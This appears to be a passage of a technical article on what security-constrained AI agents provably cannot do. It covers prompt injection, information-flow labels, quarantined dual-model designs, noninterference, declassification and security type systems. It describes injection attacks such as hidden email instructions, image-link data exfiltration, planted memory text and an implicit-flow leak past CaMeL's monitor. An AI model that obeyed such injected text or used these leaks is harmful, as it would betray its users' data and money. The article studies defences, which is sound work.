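# What constrained AI agents provably cannot do

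## Agents, constraints and the form of an impossibility claim

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, requesting an action, receiving the result, and then requesting the next action. Agents now read mail, write software and move money for their users. They can also do damage, by mistake or because an outsider has manipulated them, so engineers restrict what an agent can reach, what it can read, or what may influence its actions. But some useful tasks need the access that a restriction removes. An impossibility result is a theorem that identifies tasks no agent under a given restriction can carry out. Such theorems build on security research from the early 1980s, which studied ordinary programs, and in the last two years several groups have turned to language-model agents in particular.

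### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison summarized common usage by saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). A tool is a function in the surrounding software, such as a mail search, that the model can request. For example, an office assistant might have tools for reading mail, editing a calendar and paying invoices. Its user types a request to pay the printing company's invoice and enter the next due date in the calendar.

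*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system works. The software sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. Here, the first call searches the mail for "invoice". The software runs the search, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. The model then requests a payment, using the amount and account number in the mail, and the next tool call creates a calendar entry. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of making another tool call.

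The model only produces text. The surrounding software decides whether to run a requested call, so engineers can put a gate there, a check that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. Costa and colleagues also separate the loop from the planner, the part of the agent that decides what happens next. At every step, the planner receives the latest message and either queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes with a response. It also controls how much of the history the model receives. For example, it can store an email in memory and show the model only a name for it.

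### Prompt injection

Untrusted data is any input that an outsider could have written, such as the printing company's invoice. Web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations are usually untrusted too. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in untrusted data to make the agent act for the attacker. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to an unfamiliar address, written in white text on a white background.

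In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which force the database engine to treat the form's contents as data. A language model has no corresponding mechanism, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some passages as data and train a model to give them less weight, but as *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out, the model's computation still depends on trusted and untrusted text together. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards outside the model.

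Some attacks contain no instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent has to determine whether that statement is true, and a filter that looks for commands will not help it do so.

### Labels

To enforce rules about untrusted or secret data, software has to keep track of where data came from. It does so with labels, marks that record how trusted or how secret a piece of data is. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual scheme. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label is either public or secret. When the software derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, the new data take the more restrictive label of the two:

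ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. A finer scheme labels each document with its authorised readers. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dov another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

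The software cannot determine which passages of the input a model used, so it normally gives the model's output the join of all the labels in that input. This is cautious, but it means that once one outside email enters the office assistant's history, every later decision carries the label "untrusted".

A policy then defines which labels a tool call may carry. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules. The first permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context. The second permits the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Under the first rule, the assistant may not pay the printer after reading the printer's mail, even if the invoice is genuine.

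Two kinds of deliberate exception loosen such rules. Endorsement lets some untrusted data count as trusted, and declassification lets some secret information become public. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the appeal of endorsement with a harmless email that lists ten chores, each of which needs a consequential tool call. By endorsing the email, the user answers one question instead of approving ten calls separately, but this benefit depends entirely on the user judging the email correctly.

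### Sandbox, noninterference and quarantine

A sandbox limits which resources and channels a program can reach. The office assistant might be able to contact only the mail server, the calendar and a payment service that rejects unknown suppliers. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent may propose any call but every relevant call must pass through a trusted intermediary program. The protection depends on that program, the platform and the services behind it. It covers only what passes through the intermediary, not information the model learned elsewhere.

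Closing the channels is difficult because an assistant that cannot contact other servers by itself can still leak data through the images it displays. In an example from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), an attacker gets the assistant to display an image whose web address contains the contents of a private email, and the user's browser sends that address to the attacker's server. Willison's rules therefore bar any model that handles untrusted text from taking actions an attacker could abuse. Where private data are also present, they bar outbound links, images and any services that might leak. Willison writes that these rules seem to exclude most of what people want from an assistant.

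Noninterference requires that protected outputs do not change when forbidden inputs change. For example, the assistant must make the same payments whatever an outsider writes in an email.

Quarantine divides the work between two models, and its standard form is Willison's dual-model pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2. A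 malicious email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot start a payment, because the only model that reads it has no tools.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the output is one of those categories and pass it on. He still called the whole solution "pretty bad", citing its complexity and the poorer experience for users, who might also fall for a deceptive summary. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, developed the idea in 2025. FIDES adds the option of opening a stored variable, but it labels everything the planner decides afterwards as untrusted.

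An assistant can still do many tasks when data is hidden from it in variables. For example, it can pass a stored account number to the payment tool without seeing the number. Costa and colleagues give a harder example, a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do application. The planner cannot choose its tools for this request until it, or something that reports back to it, has read the list.

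### The parts of an impossibility claim

The claim that a restricted agent "cannot" handle the to-do list has to be made precise before it can be proved. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) collected more than a hundred impossibility proofs about systems in which several computers or processes must coordinate. Lynch found that such a proof needs separate, exact descriptions of the problem and the permitted implementations. For agents, it helps to divide these further, into four parts.

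- **The class of architectures.** An example is every agent whose planner never sees the content of incoming mail. The available tools belong to this description too.
- **The policy.** An example is that no payment may depend on untrusted data.
- **The class of tasks.** An example is every request for which the right payment depends on what a mail says.
- **The range of models.** The claim may hold for every possible model, or only for the models that exist now.

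Let *A* be the class of planners, π the policy and *T* the class of tasks. A full-strength impossibility claim is that for every planner *P* in *A*, every model *M* and every task *t* in *T*, there is some state of the mailbox and other data in which *P*, running *M*, either violates π or fails at *t*. Such a theorem excludes only success on all mailboxes. The agent may still do well on most of them, and an agent that guesses may be lucky on any one of them. Lynch observes that developers who meet such a proof often settle for a system that works with sufficiently high probability, which is a weaker goal.

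How long an impossibility claim holds depends on the range of models it covers. Costa and colleagues sometimes ask whether any possible model would let a given planner complete the task, regardless of the limits of existing models. They imagine an oracle that always chooses the best tool call. If the planner fails even with this oracle, no better model will help, and the designer has to change the architecture, the policy or the task.

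Safety guarantees can have the same range. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a small formal programming language for agents, proves that a plan will comply with policy even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote it. The proof assumes that the plan contains no endorsement and that the tool developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks in the right places. The first assumption matters in practice because both attacks that succeeded against the system used an endorsement to get past the checks.

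An impossibility proof can also depend on an assumption that looks like a technicality. Lynch and two colleagues proved that computers cannot guarantee message delivery over an unreliable channel with a limited set of packet headers, the tags that distinguish packets. Their proof assumed a bound on how many packets each message needs in the best case. Four other researchers later found a method that works without the bound, although it needs more and more packets for each successive message. The opposite mistake is to require so much that the problem becomes impossible for trivial reasons, which makes the proof uninformative. For example, a policy that no output may depend on untrusted text rules out a mail summary by definition.

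### Proofs and measurements

The claim that no agent of a given design can do something is different from the claim that today's agents fail to do it, but the literature on prompt injection often places the two side by side. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make both. In their experiment, a user authorised an assistant only to read and summarise emails, and some of the emails included a statement that the assistant had permission to reply. The open model LLaMA-3.3-70B sent a reply in 54.0% of those cases, and a version trained to resist prompt injection did so in 88.2%. These results cover only two models, and a better model might bring the rate down to zero. They also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on false context without blocking some legitimate requests, because the agent lacks the evidence to tell them apart. Better training does not supply that evidence,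 so this argument applies to better models too.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a striking improvement in practice, but it is still compatible with a small rate of failure. If each attack independently had a 2% chance of success, 129 trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. Real attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing attacks at random.

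Pessimistic forecasts are not theorems either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) says general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees, but limits this judgement to agents and defences that rely on "the current class of language models".

Many measurements of constrained agents come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 97 user tasks set in four simulated environments with 74 tools.

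| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, cloud drive) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One user task is to pay a bill in a text file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each user task with each injection task in the same environment and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report the share of user tasks the agent solves without any attack, the share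 of pairings in which it solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of pairings in which the attacker succeeds. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different years may not cover the same cases.

A low AgentDojo score alone does not show that a restriction makes tasks impossible, because the agent may have planned poorly. Kolluri and colleagues note that label-based defences have cut task completion by up to 30%. They built a planner that knows the labels and policies in advance, and left FIDES's enforcement mechanism unchanged. Without human help, the new planner beat FIDES by up to 9% in task completion, so at least that part of the loss came from poor planning and not from the restriction.

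### Kinds of argument

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind them. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation, such as Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Inductive arguments rest on the fact that finite experience fits many different rules, so a learner without prior assumptions has no basis for choosing among them. Trade-off arguments show that several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Intractability covers problems whose solutions exist but would take too much time or memory to find. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. For example, they list the claim that people cannot switch off an intelligent agent as proven only under limited assumptions.

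The remaining mechanism, indistinguishability, underlies many of the impossibility results for agents that are not allowed to read their data. Different situations can produce the same observation, and more computing power does not recover the missing information. Lynch traces all the proofs in her collection to a version of the idea that a process that observes the same thing in two executions behaves the same way in both.

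Suppose the user of the office assistant wants an invoice paid only if it is below 500 euros. Two mailboxes are identical except that the invoice is for 400 euros in one and 600 in the other. A planner that sees only the name $VAR1 has the same history in both cases, so it makes the same decision, which is wrong in one of them. Replacing the planner's model doesn't help, since the new model would receive the same input. The argument fails if the payment tool can compare amounts, or if the quarantined model may send the planner a single yes or no.

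## Noninterference and the tasks it rules out

The two-mailbox argument is a special case of a result about secrecy in ordinary programs. That result rests on a 1982 definition, and the problem behind the definition is about ten years older.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may give wrong answers, which at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. It may also pass the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

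A program can leak a customer's data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that the program's owner can read, and in ways that are harder to spot. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. If the operating system locks each file while it is open, a program that can only read files can still send signals by opening and closing one, because another program can test whether the file is locked. The program can also alternate between heavy and light computation, which slows down and speeds up other programs on the machine. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for paths like this last one, which are not meant to carry information.

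Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would close all these paths. Lampson judged it "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. He instead proposed letting the customer fix everything the program could otherwise vary, including the bill and the load on the machine. Customers who can tolerate some leakage may settle for limiting its rate. For example, a standard form for bills cuts the leak through the bill to between a few bits and tens of bits, but getting it to zero is much harder. Lampson acknowledged that while confinement guarantees that no program can leak, some programs that work unconfined will stop working.

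### The definition

Saying which programs stop working requires an exact definition of a leak. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provided one, called noninterference. The paper separates the description of a system from the security policy it should satisfy, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*. The system is a machine with states, operations and outputs. In the summary by SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with a second if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later sees.

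The definition is simplest for a program that runs once. Let *h* be the secret input, *l* the public input and *f*(*h*, *l*) the public output. Noninterference requires that

*f*(*h*₁, *l*) = *f*(*h*₂, *l*) for all *h*₁, *h*₂ and *l*.

The equation compares two runs, so a gate that checks one run at a time cannot enforce it exactly. It restricts only the public output, so the program may read the secret, compute with it and write the results to secret outputs. For example, an office assistant with access to the salary file may rank the staff by pay and show the ranking to the finance director, as long as nothing it sends to outsiders changes as a result.

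### Which tasks become impossible

A task specifies a set *A*(*h*, *l*) of acceptable public outputs for each secret *h* and public input *l*. A program carries out the task if *f*(*h*, *l*) is in *A*(*h*, *l*) for every *h* and *l*.

Suppose a noninterfering program carries out the task. For a given *l*, it produces the same output whatever the secret is, so this one output must be in *A*(*h*, *l*) for every *h*. Conversely, suppose that for every *l* there is an output that is acceptable for every *h*. A program can then produce that output without looking at *h*, and it satisfies noninterference. So a task is impossible exactly when, for some public input *l*, no single public output is acceptable for every secret:

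⋂ₕ *A*(*h*, *l*) = ∅

The proof does not depend on how *f* works, so the impossibility holds for every model. The converse assumes that the program can find a suitable output for each *l*, which may be hard to compute.

A program that checks a four-digit PIN must accept the guess 1234 if the PIN is 1234 and reject it otherwise. Noninterference requires the same answer whatever the PIN is, so no program can satisfy it and do this task. With 10,000 equally likely PINs, the answer to a single guess reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, but noninterference forbids this just as it forbids printing the PIN. Even small leaks matter because an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually find the PIN. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification*, a survey of deliberate exceptions to secrecy, that an equality test can in principle reveal an entire secret, though more slowly than printing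 it.

The program also cannot publish the exact average of a set of secret salaries, because changing one salary changes the average. It can publish an estimate only if the allowed error is large enough. Suppose every salary lies between 30,000 and 50,000 euros. If an error of 10,000 euros is acceptable, the program can publish 40,000 without opening the file. With any smaller tolerance, no single figure is close enough for every possible set of salaries.

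Comparing secrets in pairs can miss the conflict. Suppose the assistant has to offer an outsider a meeting on a free day, and the user's confidential calendar has exactly one busy day among Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Any two of the three possible calendars share a free day, but no day is free in all three, so the assistant cannot make a correct offer without revealing something about the calendar.

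### Untrusted input and trusted actions

Noninterference has a counterpart for integrity. Let *u* be the untrusted input, *t* the trusted input and *a*(*u*, *t*) the trusted actions that the agent takes. The requirement becomes

*a*(*u*₁, *t*) = *a*(*u*₂, *t*) for all *u*₁, *u*₂ and *t*,

and the same proof shows that a task is impossible exactly when, for some trusted input, no single action is acceptable for every untrusted input.

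Suppose the user tells the assistant, "Accept the meeting if the email asks for one." The email might propose a meeting on Thursday, or it might be a newsletter. The assistant should accept in the first case and do nothing in the second, but the user's instruction is the same in both. If accepting a meeting is a trusted action, the task is therefore impossible, even if every sender is honest.

Many similar tasks remain possible. The assistant can block out Thursday afternoon if the user asks for that directly. It can also read the email and show the user a summary labelled untrusted, because only trusted actions have to stay the same regardless of what the email says. If the user then types "accept", that is new trusted input. A weaker goal called explicit secrecy restricts only the direct copying of data, and its integrity version would let the email influence which action the agent chooses.

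### Timing, termination and chance

Everything so far depends on what counts as an output. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, says timing channels carry information through when something happens rather than what happens. The basic equation doesn't cover them unless *f*(*h*, *l*) includes the time.

Suppose the assistant has to search a confidential archive and then post "done" in a public channel. The message is always the same, so the task is possible under the basic definition. But the time of the post may reveal how large the archive is. If the time counts as output, the assistant has to wait as long as the longest possible search. If there is no upper limit on the length of a search, no posting time is late enough for every archive, and the task becomes impossible. Lampson had suggested slowing a program down in this way. He also warned that even a tiny effect on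 the machine's performance can carry information reliably if the sender uses a suitable code, though perhaps very slowly.

Some versions of noninterference compare only runs that finish. They permit a program that posts "all clear" if a confidential audit finds no problem and otherwise runs forever without posting anything. Every run that finishes posts the same message, yet an outsider who sees no message has good reason to suspect a problem. A version that treats running forever as an observable result rules out both this program and the task of posting an all-clear only when the audit finds no problem.

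Random choices complicate the definition further. Nondeducibility is the weaker requirement that an observer can never rule out any secret. The Purdue University slides compare it with noninterference using a stream cipher, which disguises each bit of a message by combining it with a key bit. The cipher fails noninterference because, for a fixed key, a different message gives a different ciphertext. It satisfies nondeducibility, but it would still do so if each key bit were 0 with 99% probability, and then each ciphertext bit would almost always match the message bit.

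A probabilistic version of noninterference requires the public outputs to have the same probabilities for every secret. It accepts the cipher if the key is fair and rejects it if the key is biased. It also allows a program to guess. In the calendar example, an assistant that picks one of the three days at random offers a free day two times out of three.

Guessing helps less when a task has two opposite answers. Suppose one secret requires "accept" and another requires "reject", and the program is right with probability *p* in each case. It then answers "accept" with probability *p* for the first secret and 1 − *p* for the second. Noninterference requires these probabilities to be equal, so *p* is one half. Sabelfeld and Sands also describe approximate noninterference, which tolerates a small chance ε of telling secrets apart. If the two probabilities may differ by at most ε, then 2*p* − 1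 ≤ ε, so the program can be right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2, which is ε/2 better than tossing a coin.

### A memory that hides its failures

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent loses in everyday use when its design enforces such a rule. The paper describes a memory that keeps information between sessions. If such a memory is unprotected, an attacker can plant text on a web page that the agent saves in one session and acts on in a later one. In PerMIT, the planner does not see saved text from outside unless someone has approved it. As in the dual-model pattern, a quarantined model searches the memory, and the planner receives only a handle, which is a name for the result.

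In one example, the user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to the user's sister. The planner requests a search, receives a handle and requests an email with that handle as its text. A gate then shows the user the exact text behind the handle. The user accepts if the text is the phone number, and the email goes out, but rejects it if it is an instruction that an attacker planted.

It follows from the indistinguishability argument that the planner receives the same handle even when the search finds nothing or the quarantined model fails. Outsiders can influence the memory's contents and size, so a "not found" message would let them influence the planner's next step.

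The main theorem compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed instructions, random choices and trusted memory, but with different untrusted content. Let *D*(ρ) be the complete record of what the system showed for review and what the reviewers decided, and let *B*(ρ) be the planner's behaviour. Then

*D*(ρ₁) = *D*(ρ₂) ⟹ *B*(ρ₁) = *B*(ρ₂).

Untrusted content can affect the planner only by changing the record. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user case of the theorem in Lean 4, a proof-checking program. The theorem does not cover timing or termination. It also applies to a mathematical model of the software, so a faulty implementation could still break the guarantee.

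The theorem also identifies ordinary tasks that the planner cannot carry out on its own:

- **Using a fallback.** The planner cannot follow the instruction "look in memory for the dentist's number, and search the web only if it isn't there". It can search the web every time, or ask someone to review what the memory search returned.
- **Retrying after an error.** PerMIT treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, including error messages. The planner learns that its call went through the system but not whether the payment succeeded, so it cannot retry only after a failure unless someone first approves the error message for it to read.
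- **Skipping one bad item.** Suppose the agent has to send reminders to twenty addresses from a saved web page. The reviewer must accept all twenty or the whole batch stops, so one planted address blocks nineteen good ones.

The batch rule exists because separate answers for each page of the list would reveal the number of pages to the planner, and an outsider can influence that number. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that every secure design needs this rule, and a design that padded every list to a fixed length might avoid the problem.

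### Declassification and endorsement

Few useful systems satisfy noninterference without exceptions. A declassification rule weakens the equation by naming something that the program may reveal. Let φ(*h*, *l*) be that information. The program must then satisfy

*f*(*h*₁, *l*) = *f*(*h*₂, *l*) whenever φ(*h*₁, *l*) = φ(*h*₂, *l*).

A task is now impossible only if, for some public input, two or more secrets with the same value of φ have no acceptable output in common. For the PIN checker, φ is whether the guess is right, which makes the task possible. For the salary file, φ is the average.

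Even a precise rule may release more than its author intended. If the average of ten salaries is 40,000 euros and the average after a new colleague arrives is 41,000, anyone who knows both averages can calculate that the new colleague earns 51,000. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record four digits of a customer's credit card. The rule limits how many digits the shop may release but doesn't specify who chooses them, so an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase until the number is complete. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore classify declassification rules by what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

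An exception must also leave the rest of the protection in place. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a naive rule that accepts a program if any two runs either give the same public outputs or include a declassification. This rule would accept a program that declassifies one harmless fact and then publishes every other secret it holds.

Robust declassification limits who controls the release. It requires that an attacker who can change the untrusted input can't distinguish any secrets that an attacker who only watches could not. Suppose a user allows the office assistant to send a client one document from a confidential folder. If the user picks the document, the release can be robust. If the client's email determines the choice, an attacker can ask for the most valuable document. But the requirement also rules out the useful request "send the client whichever document they ask for".

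Endorsement can make that request possible again if the user reads the client's email and approves the choice. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a corresponding notion of robust endorsement, in which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse.

### Deciding when to make an exception

Even with these exceptions, someone still has to make the hard decisions about which secrets to release and which emails to trust. Sabelfeld and Sands accept this for declassification. The reason for releasing information depends on the application, and they leave it to the design stage. PerMIT's guarantee about tool calls also depends on such decisions, because it assumes that whoever approves a value intends the agent to use it with that tool. A language model acting as reviewer may get this wrong.

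Jiang and colleagues tested several reviewers on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory and a later request triggers it. The table gives the range across four models. Usefulness is the average score on seven kinds of harmless memory task.

| Reviewer at the gate | Usefulness | Harmless requests rejected | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 89–97% | 0% | 0–10% |
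| Ideal user, always right | 89–97% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent's own model | 83–93% | 9–14% | 0% |
| Small model (Qwen-3.5-2B) | 78–87% | 17–26% | 0% |
| Small model (Qwen-3.5-4B) | 71–84% | 8–32% | 0% |

With an ideal reviewer, the agent remains very useful, so most tasks in the benchmark can pass through the gate. Mistaken rejections by real models reduce usefulness by up to 20 percentage points. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because even a reviewer that accepted everything let through no attacks on two of the models and 10% on the other two, so there were few attacks for the real reviewers to catch. Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their text to fool a particular reviewer.

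The benchmark also produced roughly one approval request per harmless check. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to review these requests, or how carefully they would read them after reviewing many.

Approvals can also permit more than the user intended. In PerMIT, an approval covers one exact value for one tool, and the agent can reuse it. If a user approves an address for the email tool and separately approves a confidential paragraph for the same tool, the agent can send that paragraph to that address without asking again, even though the user never approved that combination.

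Still, the exceptions make the problem smaller by limiting the influence of untrusted text to particular decisions, which a designer can list, record and check closely. But no reviewer can judge an email on its merits without being influenced by it. A reviewer whose decision never depends on the email will wrongly reject a harmless one or wrongly approve a malicious one. Read strictly, robust endorsement therefore rules out approving harmless emails while rejecting malicious ones, for the same reason that the integrity rule ruled out accepting a meeting on request.

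## Security type systems and the safe programs they reject

Noninterference depends on a program's outputs for every pair of secrets, so testing a few runs cannot establish it. A security type system checks the program's text instead. It labels each variable and accepts the program only if every instruction obeys its rule. The checker is sound if every program it accepts satisfies noninterference. By Rice's theorem, any sound checker that always gives an answer rejects some safe programs. A rejection can therefore mean that no safe program does the task, or only that the checker failed to recognise this one as safe.

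### Rules for assignments and branches

Dorothy and Peter Denning published rules of this kind in 1977 but supported them only with informal arguments. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned the rules into a type system and proved it sound.

In their system each variable has a fixed level, *L* for public or *H* for secret, with *L* ≤ *H*. Commands have levels too. A command of type τ cmd may assign only to variables at level τ or above. The rule for assignment is:

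if variable *x* has level τ and expression *e* has level τ, then *x* := *e* has type τ cmd.

The checker may raise the security level of an expression but never lower it, so it lets a program copy a public value into a secret variable but rejects "public := secret".

Secrets can also leak through the choice of a branch. In an example from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a program sets a public variable to 0 if the secret is even and to 1 if it is odd. No instruction copies the secret, yet the public variable ends up holding its last bit. The rule for branches prevents this:

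if *e* has level τ, and *c* and *c*′ both have type τ cmd, then "if *e* then *c* else *c*′" has type τ cmd.

When the condition reads a secret, τ must be *H*, so both branches may assign only to secret variables. The same rule applies to loops. For example, if the office assistant's code branches on the salary file, neither branch may write to an outgoing email.

The soundness theorem compares two runs of an accepted program. If the two starting memories agree on every variable at level τ or below, and both runs finish, then the final memories also agree on those variables. The proof goes through the run instruction by instruction:

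- An assignment to a visible variable reads only visible variables, so both runs compute the same value.
- At a branch with a visible condition, both runs go the same way.
- At a branch with a hidden condition the runs may separate, but neither branch can change a visible variable.

The same rules protect integrity if "trusted" replaces "public" and "untrusted" replaces "secret". But Volpano and colleagues found that their theorem fails once the language has an operator that turns untrusted data into trusted data. They thought it would be hard to say what the checker still guaranteed.

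### A safe program that fails the check

Suppose the assistant runs this code, in which the salary is secret and the reply is public:

```
if salary > 50000 then reply := "Thank you"
                  else reply := "Thank you"
```

The reply is the same for every salary, so the program satisfies noninterference. The checker still rejects it, because the condition is secret and both branches assign to a public variable. The rules check each branch separately and never compare the two. The user can fix this by deleting the condition, which gives an equivalent program that passes.

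In this simple language, a similar rewrite works for every safe program that always finishes. The new program runs the old one twice, on separate copies of its variables. In the public copy, all variables are public and a fixed value such as 0 replaces each secret. In the secret copy, all variables are secret and the program uses the real secrets. The new program takes its public outputs from the public copy and its secret outputs from the secret copy. It passes the check because nothing moves from the secret copy to the public one. Because the old program is safe, its public outputs are the same with 0 as with the real secrets, so the new program produces the same outputs as the old one.

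This technique, called secure multi-execution, doesn't require knowing whether the old program was safe. It turns an unsafe program into a safe one with different outputs. So for programs that always finish, the type system limits how programmers can write them but doesn't rule out any task that noninterference allows. Checking a PIN is still impossible, because no safe program can do it.

Agents make the rewrite more expensive. Two copies mean twice as many model calls, and a payment must happen in only one of them.

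### Labels that change as the program runs

Fixed labels also rule out some safe programs that reuse a variable. If *h* is secret and *l* is public, the program "*l* := *h*; *l* := 0" ends with *l* equal to 0 whatever the secret was, but Volpano and colleagues' system rejects it because the first assignment copies a secret into a public variable.

*On Flow-Sensitive Security Types* (Hunt and Sands, 2006) presents flow-sensitive typing, in which a variable's label can change from one instruction to the next. After *x* := *e*, the new label of *x* is the join of the label of *e* and the labels of the conditions around the assignment. In the example, *l* is secret after the first instruction and public again after the second, so the type system accepts the program.

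It still misses some safe programs. Hunt and Sands give this one:

```
if h = 0 then l := h
         else l := 0
```

Both branches set *l* to 0, since the first runs only when *h* is 0. The checker doesn't use that fact, and labels *l* secret because the assignments are under a secret condition.

Hunt and Sands also showed how to add variables to any program that passes their checker, producing an equivalent program that passes with fixed labels. In the first example, the programmer can store *h* in a new secret variable and use *l* only for the 0. Flow-sensitive typing therefore makes programs easier to write but doesn't make new tasks possible.

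### Why watching a single run is not enough

A monitor tracks labels while the program runs, instead of checking all its text beforehand. When labels are fixed, this has the advantage that the monitor can ignore code that never runs. Sabelfeld and Russo, in *From dynamic to static and back*, showed that such a monitor can give the same guarantee as the Dennings' rules while accepting more programs.

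With changing labels, the advantage disappears. In 2010, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, proved that no monitor can have all four of these properties:

- **It does not look ahead.** Later instructions do not affect how it treats the current one.
- **It does not look aside.** At a branch, it ignores the code that the program skips.
- **It is sound.** Public outputs reveal nothing about secrets, apart from what an observer can learn when a run stops making progress.
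- **It is permissive.** It runs every program that passes Hunt and Sands's checker without changing its behaviour.

A monitor with the first two properties is "purely dynamic". The proof uses a program in which *h* is a secret bit, and *b* and *l* are public and start at 0:

```
if h = 1 then b := 1 else skip;
if b ≠ 1 then l := 1 else skip;
output l
```

If *h* is 1, then *b* becomes 1, the program skips the assignment to *l*, and the output is 0. If *h* is 0, then *b* stays 0 and the output is 1. The public output therefore reveals the secret. Removing either assignment makes the program safe:

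| Program | Output if *h* = 1 | Output if *h* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 |
| Without "*l* := 1" | 0 | 0 |
| Without "*b* := 1" | 1 | 1 |

Both shortened programs pass Hunt and Sands's checker, so a permissive monitor has to run them unchanged. When *h* is 1, it must therefore let the program without "*l* := 1" print 0. The original program does the same thing in this case, because it skips "*l* := 1". A monitor that ignores skipped code cannot tell the two runs apart, so it must also let the original print 0.

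When *h* is 0, the monitor must let the program without "*b* := 1" print 1. The original again differs only in code that it skips, so the monitor must let it print 1 too. The monitor is therefore unsound, because it lets the original print 0 for one secret and 1 for the other.

This is the indistinguishability argument again, with two programs in place of the two mailboxes. The monitor cannot tell the programs apart. The theorem doesn't make any task impossible, because a programmer could replace the shortened programs with "output 0" and "output 1", which any reasonable monitor would allow.

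Russo and Sabelfeld also show how a hybrid monitor can avoid this limit. When the program branches on a secret, the monitor scans the skipped branch and marks every variable assigned there as secret. They proved that this monitor is sound and accepts every program that the flow-sensitive checker accepts. It also accepts some that the checker rejects, such as a program that would print a secret only in a branch it never reaches. They left open how often the difference between monitors and checkers matters in real code.

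The problem has already appeared in CaMeL, Google DeepMind's agent system, which tracks labels while it runs code that its planning model wrote. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that could leak whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold, using a trick that dates from 1974. A flag called "rich" starts out true, and the program sets it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. The program can then email an attacker if the flag is true.

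### One label or many

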